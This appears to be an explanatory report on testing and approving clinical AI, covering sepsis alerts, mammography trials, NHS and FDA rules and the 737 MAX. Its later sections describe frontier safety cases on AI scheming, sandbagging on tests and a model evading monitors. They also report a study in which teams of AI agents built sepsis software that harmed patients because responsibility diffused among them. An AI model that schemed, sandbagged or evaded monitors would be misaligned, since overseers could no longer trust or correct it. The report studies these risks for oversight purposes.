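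Two months of silent running would include only about 40 deteriorating patients. If the alarm flagged 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse like the one in the kidney model but not a fall from 85% to 80%. The hospital must also decide beforehand what the trial team should do if it sees a high score for a patient nobody is treating. Telling the ward spoils the trial for that patient, but keeping quiet is hard to defend. The team could look at the scores only after patients have gone home, but it might then see some correct warnings too late to help.

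So far no nurse has seen a score. In a small supervised introduction, one ward uses the alarm but keeps its old rounds. Someone watches how the nurses respond and can switch the alarm off. The hospital may find that nurses save up flags for the end of a round, or that the doctor's pager has no signal in the basement. Borycki and colleagues explain that conventional software testing misses many errors like these because they arise from the urgency and complexity of real care. However, one ward will see few of the alarm's own mistakes, so the hospital still needs simulated cases with misleading scores, like those in the nurse experiment.

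The last step is to find out whether patients do better with the alarm. Starting it on different wards at different times, preferably in random order, lets the hospital compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. This is more reliable than comparing the months before and after it starts, because a mild winter or a new senior nurse could also reduce late responses. The comparison should cover every patient, since nurses who answer flags have less time for other patients.

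Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, introduced an alert for deteriorating patients hospital by hospital. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* that patients whose risk score reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if their hospital had the system, after adjusting for differences between patients. Nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts before contacting the hospital's rapid-response team. A hospital that bought the same scoring software but sent every alert straight to the ward could not assume it would get the same benefit.

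### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported AUROCs, a measure of how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without, of 0.76 to 0.83.

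Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), found an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model could have most helped the sepsis patients whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics. It flagged 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

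Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair for the alert threshold, and it is a good reason to validate the model locally. But changing the threshold does not change the AUROC, which is calculated from patients' scores across all thresholds.

Part of the gap probably came from how Epic built and tested the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that the model used antibiotics as an input. Such a model can score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having an infection, much like the alarm that learned from lactate orders. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations at other hospitals with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse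 than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools, including those for outcomes other than sepsis, performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Epic measured AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the first version running silently in the background, and found that the second did better at all four.

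| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

All four health systems had tuned the model on their own data, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more patients than it expected. A hospital also can't tell from the AUROC alone how many false alarms its nurses will get. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its flags were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

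In the last row, the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour for patients who have no blood count yet. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of the total, and the hospital needs another way to find patients who arrive with sepsis.

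The alerts would also take up a lot of staff time. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert. They measured accuracy and warning time but not whether patients did better.

These health systems collected their data after they had switched on the new version, and nobody had previously published an outside evaluation of it across several centres. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

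### Testing the whole arrangement in Swedish breast screening

Swedish researchers measured the effect on care, the last step, on a scale few hospitals could match. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with screening in which AI helps decide how many radiologists read each one.

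The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that, in the AI group, the software sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. Because the trial compared complete screening arrangements, its results include any effect, good or bad, that the AI had on the radiologists' judgement.

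The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. The earlier screening missed some of them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports the sensitivity and specificity. The numbers of cancers below are calculated from these figures.

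| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but there were so few that the true difference could be anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore supports the claim that the new arrangement misses no more cancers than the old one, within a modest margin, but does not prove that it misses fewer. This is still valuable, because earlier results showed that the new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%.

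The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Two large random groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but 420 were diagnosed in the group screened with AI and 355 in the group screened without it. Screening with AI may have found some of the additional cancers years early, to the patients' benefit. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds raise the sensitivity figure because it counts every cancer found as a success.

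The trial took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so another hospital could not assume that newly qualified radiologists would do as well when reading alone. The main results appeared three years after the last woman joined, and a developer may have replaced the software by then.

### What English law asks of the developer and the hospital

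English law requires part of this work. DCB0129, the standard for developers, and DCB0160, the standard for adopting organisations, have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that adopters are legally required to comply.

Each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, who oversees the risk assessment. Each keeps a hazard log, which records what could harm a patient, why it might happen, what controls are in place and what risk remains. Each then summarises the results in a safety case report. A developer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to assess its own deployment. One entry for the alarm might look like this:

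| | Developer's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The score stays low while a patient deteriorates | A deteriorating patient waits too long for a doctor |
| Cause | The blood pressure reading is hours old | The manager has halved the rounds in which nurses take readings |
| Control | After four hours the screen shows "no current score" | Rounds return to every four hours, and the nurse in charge checks anyone without a score |
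| Evidence | A software test with delayed readings | An audit of reading times over one month |
| Remaining risk | Staff may ignore the message | An agency nurse may not know what the message means |

The hospital becomes responsible for controlling the risk that the developer has not removed. If the hospital never reads the developer's report, or never writes its own, nobody deals with that risk.

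The standards are becoming outdated. The current release of NHS Digital's *DCB0129* (2018) dates from June 2018. According to HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards*, NHS England is reviewing both standards partly because developers have moved away from the "waterfall" method, in which they finish one planned stage before starting the next. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026. Until a revision takes effect, hospitals must follow the existing standards, although NHS England admits that they do not deal adequately with AI.

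### How many hospitals do the checks?

No central body monitors compliance with the English standards. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues therefore sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital tools they used and how many of these had the required safety cases. They received 204 replies, of which 147 had enough detail to calculate compliance (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025).

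In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had safety cases under both standards. Thirteen organisations had both for every tool, and 16 had none. Across all the tools with data, 17.3% had both and 70.1% had neither. That 17.3% is about half the average organisation's rate of 34.7%, so organisations with many tools seem to have both safety cases for a smaller share of them.

These figures cover all digital tools, and most are probably not AI. A tool can also be safe without a safety case or dangerous with one. Still, the replies suggest that some hospitals don't know which tools they use. NHS provider trusts reported having between 3 and 1,115 tools each, a range that differences in size can hardly explain. A hospital that can't list its tools can't check whether updates have made their safety cases out of date.

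The best evidence for the United States comes from surveys. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, such as worse predictions for one ethnic group. For 2024, the US government's health IT office reported 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Practice seems to be improving, but hospitals were describing their own work, and a "yes" could mean a thorough study or a quick look at one model.

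Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test predictive models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger groups or built their own models. Most hospitals with predictive models got them from their records supplier, so a poorer hospital may start using a model that comes with its records software even though it has no one to test it.

Small hospitals also have too few patients. One with five deteriorating patients a month would need eight years to collect the 480 cases that the larger hospital gathered in two. By then its patients, staff, equipment and alarm would have changed. Even with a generous budget, a small hospital would have to pool data with similar hospitals.

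### The National Commission's proposals

In September 2025 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. In its call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

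One recommendation is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. A new AI product would first be used under close supervision and strict limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once it was shown to work safely. Approval would then include something like the supervised ward introduction, so the regulator would see evidence about the people and the product together.

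The Commission also wants to share responsibility more clearly. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that contracts would set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each maintain. For the alarm, a contract might require the developer to report any fall in accuracy and the hospital to keep up its four-hourly rounds. This is partly to keep frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a product is in use. The Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, a response to the call for evidence, argues that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility rather than shared responsibility. A contract would therefore help only if it named who does each task, because under a clause such as "both parties will monitor performance", each party could easily leave the monitoring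 to the other.

The government would develop an "AI readiness toolbox" to help hospitals judge whether they have the governance and risk controls to use a particular product. Hospitals would share their methods and, in return, see the practices other hospitals are developing. This could save a small hospital from having to design its own silent trial, though the hospital would still need staff to run one.

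Readiness could also decide who gets new products first. MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) record proposals to accredit providers with high levels of AI readiness so that they could offer earlier access. It is sensible to try a new alarm where staff are best able to catch its mistakes, but evidence from such hospitals may not carry over to one with fewer nurses and a poor network, where the alarm is more likely to fail. At least one later stage should therefore include ordinary hospitals and give them extra support during the trial.

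On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, which so far mostly means further work. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government will "explore" staged authorisation and publish a full plan by spring 2027. *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that the MHRA will consult next year on how to classify AI devices. The MHRA has also started a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulatory methods with developers and hospitals, to test ways of monitoring products after deployment. A hospital buying an alarm in December 2026 still has to follow the existing rules.

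### Burden and delay

The main practical objection is that hospitals lack the staff to do all this. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale needed. The compliance figures suggest it currently doesn't. If hospitals are given new duties but no more clinical safety officers and analysts, they could end up doing more paperwork without doing more testing.

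Delay can also harm patients, who go without a useful tool while the hospital tests it. In the earlier illustration, the alarm led to 138 more timely responses per 1,000 deteriorating patients. With 20 such patients a month, a three-month delay would mean about eight fewer timely responses. But in the first hospital, the alarm and the changes around it added three late responses a month, so skipping the tests would have done more harm than that within three months.

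Which mistake is worse depends on how likely the alarm is to cause harm and how long the hospital would take to notice. If noticing takes a year, a harmful alarm causes 36 late responses, and three months of testing that reliably exposes the harm is worthwhile when the chance of a harmful alarm is above about one in five. If the hospital already monitors response times closely and would notice within three months, the chance would have to be nearly one in two for the same testing to be worthwhile. Good monitoring therefore makes it reasonable to start using the alarm sooner, as long as the hospital is willing to switch it off.

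The hospital can also shorten the delay by running the silent trial while it trains nurses and negotiates the contract. It could skip most of the steps for a tool that cannot affect treatment, such as one that predicts how many meals the kitchen will need. Hospitals with the same records system could test the alarm's accuracy together, which would also give small hospitals enough cases. Each hospital would still have to choose its own threshold and watch its own nurses use the alarm.

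## Can one approval cover AI that changes or has no fixed task?

A hospital that has finished these checks has evidence about one version of the alarm, used for one purpose, on its wards as they were at the time. That evidence can go out of date when the wards change or the developer changes the model. Both problems have workable solutions, but a general-purpose model is harder to approve because it has no single purpose to collect evidence about.

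### The ward changes and the model stays the same

Even a frozen model can get worse when its input data changes. The hospital might buy breathing monitors that read slightly higher than the old ones, or start admitting older patients. Engineers call this change drift, and to monitor it, the hospital keeps comparing current data with the data it had when it approved the alarm.

Changes in the number of flags show up quickly. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the new monitors raise the alarm's flags from six a day to nine. The weekly count would rise from 42 to 63, and chance alone would seldom move it by more than about 13. But the count doesn't show whether the alarm has become worse, since a cold week with sicker patients would also raise it.

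Patient outcomes are better evidence, but they take longer to collect. With 20 deteriorating patients a month, the hospital has 60 cases after three months. If it investigates whenever the alarm has flagged 42 or fewer of them, it will detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 65% about five times in six. If the rate is still 80%, it will investigate needlessly about 4% of the time.

A successful alarm may also seem to be failing, because patients who get early treatment can look like false alarms in the record. Suppose 100 patients are heading for deterioration and the alarm flags 80 of them. Nurses treat 40 of those early enough to prevent it. The records then show 60 deteriorations, of which the alarm flagged 40, so the catch rate appears to have dropped from 80% to 67%. Retraining the model on these records would also teach it that the 40 rescued patients had never been in danger. The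 hospital therefore needs clinicians to review a sample of flagged patients who were treated and did not deteriorate.

Nurses' behaviour can drift too, and the manager's monthly report on response times should show this. The hospital should also decide beforehand who investigates a warning and whether the alarm stays on during the investigation.

### The developer changes the model

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A developer that wanted to retrain its model every few months would spend much of its time waiting, and might leave known faults in place to avoid resubmitting. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so the developer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

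The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things. The developer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, including the pass marks. And it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use throughout. A plan for the alarm might sort changes like this:

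| Change | In the plan? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newer records from adult general wards | Yes | Release if it passes the tests |
| Correct for a new make of breathing monitor | Yes | Release if it passes the tests |
| Read nurses' written notes as well | No | New review, because the planned tests don't cover text |
| Score children | No | New review, because the intended use changes |
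| Page the doctor directly | No | New review, because the nurse no longer decides |

Suppose the plan requires a test on 1,000 deteriorating patients whose records the developer has never used. To pass, the new version must catch a share of these patients no more than two percentage points below the current version's share, and no more than three points below it in any listed group. It may also raise at most 10% more flags than the current version.

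The developer retrains the model. It now catches 840 of the 1,000 patients instead of 800, and raises 8% more flags. But among the 150 patients with chronic lung disease, it catches 81, while the old version caught 90. Because that is a fall of six percentage points, the developer is not allowed to release the update. Some of the fall could be chance because the group is small, but the plan puts the burden of proof on the developer. The team adds more records of lung patients, retrains the model, and tests it on 1,000 new patients. It catches 830, compared with 800 for the old version, and passes in every group.

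Even an update that passes can cause problems on the ward. The net gain of 30 patients might consist of 70 whom only the new version catches and 40 whom only the old version caught. If nurses have learned which patients the old version tended to miss, they may not know to watch these 40 themselves. The hospital should check whether the 40 differ in kind from the patients the old version missed and, if they do, repeat its test of nurses and alarm together.

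The pass marks also allow slow decline. Ten updates could each lower the catch rate by two percentage points and still pass, taking it from 80% to 60%. A good plan therefore compares every new version with both the one the FDA originally reviewed and the one it would replace.

The FDA's approval of the plan covers the product, but the hospital still has to check each update locally. Retraining can shift the whole range of scores, which would make the hospital's threshold wrong. Epic's sepsis model similarly needed very different thresholds in different health systems. The hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one for a week or two and compare the number of flags. That is too short to measure the catch rate, so the hospital has to rely on the developer's test for it. The hospital should also be able to go back to the old version.

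### A system with no single task

A change control plan depends on a fixed intended use, and so does the usual process of deriving requirements from hazards and tests from requirements. A general-purpose model has no fixed intended use, so this process fails at its first step, identifying hazards.

Suppose the hospital gives its nurses an assistant, built on a large language model, that can read patients' records and answer questions. On Monday a nurse asks it to summarise the night for the handover. On Tuesday she asks which of her patients she should worry about, and it names two. She is now using the assistant as a deterioration alarm, though nobody has tested it as one, chosen a threshold or counted the patients it misses.

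Scores on standard tests are not enough to approve an AI that changes or has no fixed task. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that differences in how people phrase questions, adapt their work and interpret answers can decide whether a deployment succeeds, but that standard tests treat these differences as noise. The model's own randomness adds to the variation. A manager told that a system has an "11% hallucination rate" still doesn't know 11% of what, or for whom. Schwartz and Waters propose large trials in which panels of people use commercial systems on realistic tasks and describe what they did with the answers. They report no results, and the trials would replace high-stakes tasks with safer substitutes, so a hospital would still need evidence from its own wards.

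One response is to narrow the use and confine the system. The hospital could allow the assistant only to write handover summaries. The assistant could read the record but not change it, and each sentence of a summary would link to the entry it came from. The usual chain from hazard to test then works again. For example, the hospital can test the assistant on a few hundred past handovers to see whether its summaries omit a falling blood pressure. Bye and Adelard recommend similar limits for AI in nuclear plants.

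The hospital must then make sure that the limits hold. If it reads a random 200 of the month's questions and finds none outside the permitted use, it can rule out a misuse rate above about 1.5%. In a month with 3,000 questions, up to about 45 could still fall outside the permitted use. Narrowing the use also gives up much of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

The other response is to argue that the model is safe enough whatever people ask of it. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have begun to publish such arguments. These arguments focus on catastrophic harm, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety work. Even if one were fully convincing, the hospital would still not know whether the assistant leaves a falling blood pressure out of a handover.

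Safety engineers have also criticised how developers build these arguments. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that published work on frontier safety cases mostly tries to justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. They point out that in aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe to use draws on engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of it. They want developers to start from hazards and record how choices about data and training reduced them.

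This is harder for a frontier model than for an engine, because developers discover some of the model's abilities only after training. But a developer can decide before training which data to leave out and what result would make it stop. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests are rigorous and could form an important part of a fuller safety case.

### What outside reviewers found

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

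1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised the case's clear structure and the public release of its tests, but found serious gaps.

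The case leaves parts of its scope unclear. It doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. It doesn't specify whether "the model" includes the tools and memory that users attach to it. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also doesn't specify what behaviour would make it invalid, so it lacks the triggers for a new review that a change control plan would set. Yet DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that the case describes as missing.

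The reviewers also challenged the first premise with examples of people who caused great damage without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike losses exceed the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate harm, but they still weaken the premise because a model with the same access might do the same damage through one change that looks ordinary.

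For the second premise, the reviewers judged that the test results moderately support the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use. One reason for the weak support is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence with likelihood ratios, like the one in the earlier example about the alarm's 500 records. They found that the exercise helped their thinking but that its output was not directly useful. The team published verbal grades instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective.

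The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of the gaps may be in what DeepMind published rather than in what it knew.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues more cautiously in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment (aims or behaviour its developers did not intend) should do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Using several barriers is sensible, but they may not be independent. A model that hid its aims well enough to pass the alignment tests might also be good at evading the monitors, just as the alarm and the nurse can miss the same patient.

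The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

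This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It did heavily redact a deeper study from the following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outside readers can therefore see METR's conclusions about risk but can't check most of the reasoning.

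Both reviews found the argument too weak to establish its conclusion. The conclusion may well be true, and neither review showed that the models were dangerous. A conclusion that relies on a model's limited abilities also won't last long, because the next model will probably be more capable.

### Agents that work in teams

A developer can also split a job among a team of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether a test result for one agent holds for a team of copies, using software similar to the hospital alarm.

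The researchers asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers judged the program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents had to choose between the safety and cost targets, because a program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 of the 100 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

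In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. They repeated the experiment with a program that recommends news articles, where the choice was between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

| Model | Team's safety score below the single agent's, sepsis | Same, news |
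|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

The sepsis score is the percentage of cases caught, and the news score is the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So an assessor can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

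The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. On average across the models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the gap shrank to about 4 points. Similarly, nobody at the first hospital was responsible for how long patients waited.

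Having the agents review each other's work made little difference, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis catch rate by 26 points on average. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy on both tasks.

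All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. The explanation also held less well for the news task. A language model judged from the transcripts who had tested or fixed what, and it had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence. The study compares teams with what a single agent would choose, so a team that matches the single agent is not necessarily safe. Even so, the findings of Srinivasan and colleagues give assessors a good reason to treat the number of agents, their roles and their authority as part of the approved design. If a supplier splits one agent's job among nine, the hospital should ask for a new test even if the underlying model is the same.

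Evidence from real wards is scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, found 28 published reports, but only 13 clearly described an AI agent, meaning a system that takes several steps towards a goal, adjusts to what it finds, and uses outside tools or acts on its surroundings. Two of those 13 evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. None of the 28 tested what happens after an AI error, such as who is held responsible or how the patient gets redress. The review covers journal articles up to September 2026, so hospitals may be using agents that no article has described.

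El Arab and colleagues also found no proof that agents reduce nurses' total work, because studies usually timed only one part of a task. Suppose an agent drafts a handover note and saves the nurse five minutes of writing. Checking the note takes her four minutes, and one note in ten contains a mistake that takes 15 minutes to sort out. On average, she spends half a minute more per note than before. If she stops checking to save time, the mistakes reach the next shift.

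## Who decides that the evidence is sufficient?

A hospital can complete all its checks and still disagree with the developer about whether the alarm is ready, so the outcome may depend on who decides. Checking a product against the requirements that apply to it is called conformity assessment. The developer can declare that its own product complies (first-party assessment), the customer can judge it (second-party), or an independent body can (third-party). A regulator can also keep a product off the market.

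| Who decides | What they can see | What they know best | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design records, discarded versions, failed tests | The product | Sales and an early launch, but also liability and reputation |
| Independent assessor | Whatever the developer hands over or the law lets them demand | Assessment methods and similar products | Fees, often from the developer |
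| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, and reports on many products | The rules and past failures | Blame for accidents, and complaints about delay |
| Adopting organisation | Its own patients, staff and incidents | The place of use | Better care, responsibility for harm, and money already spent |

The hospital has good reason to worry about harm on its wards. But once it has signed a contract and promised its board results, it also has a reason to overlook bad news.

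### The Boeing 737 MAX

The manufacturer, the regulator and the airlines that bought the 737 MAX were all satisfied that it was safe. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. The flight-control software was conventional and not trained on data, so the case concerns how people judged the evidence.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. False readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on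 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined how Boeing had assessed this failure. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with their normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That classification determined how much protection and evidence the design needed.

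Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the heavier controls. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing therefore tested how pilots responded to one symptom, not whether they could work out which of several was most urgent, as the accident crews had to.

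AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing allowed about four seconds for a pilot to respond. Earlier evidence indicated that this assumption was too optimistic. Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to switch off the stabiliser motor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They landed safely, but the captain did not say in his report that they had switched off the motor, and the next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

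After the crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered an expansion of the existing pilot procedure, so safety still depended on how pilots responded. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew did use the switches. By then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches later returned to their normal position and MCAS acted again.

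### Delegation and compliance

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. These employees know the design, and without them the FAA would need many more specialists. But the employees work for a company that wants its aircraft approved. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the committee's five main themes, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

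The committee's report calls the result regulatory capture, meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it gives the majority's view, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and about two dozen official interviews to work from.

Assessors with greater independence might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. An outsider who checked the paperwork against those rules could have approved the aircraft too. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had warned that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory.

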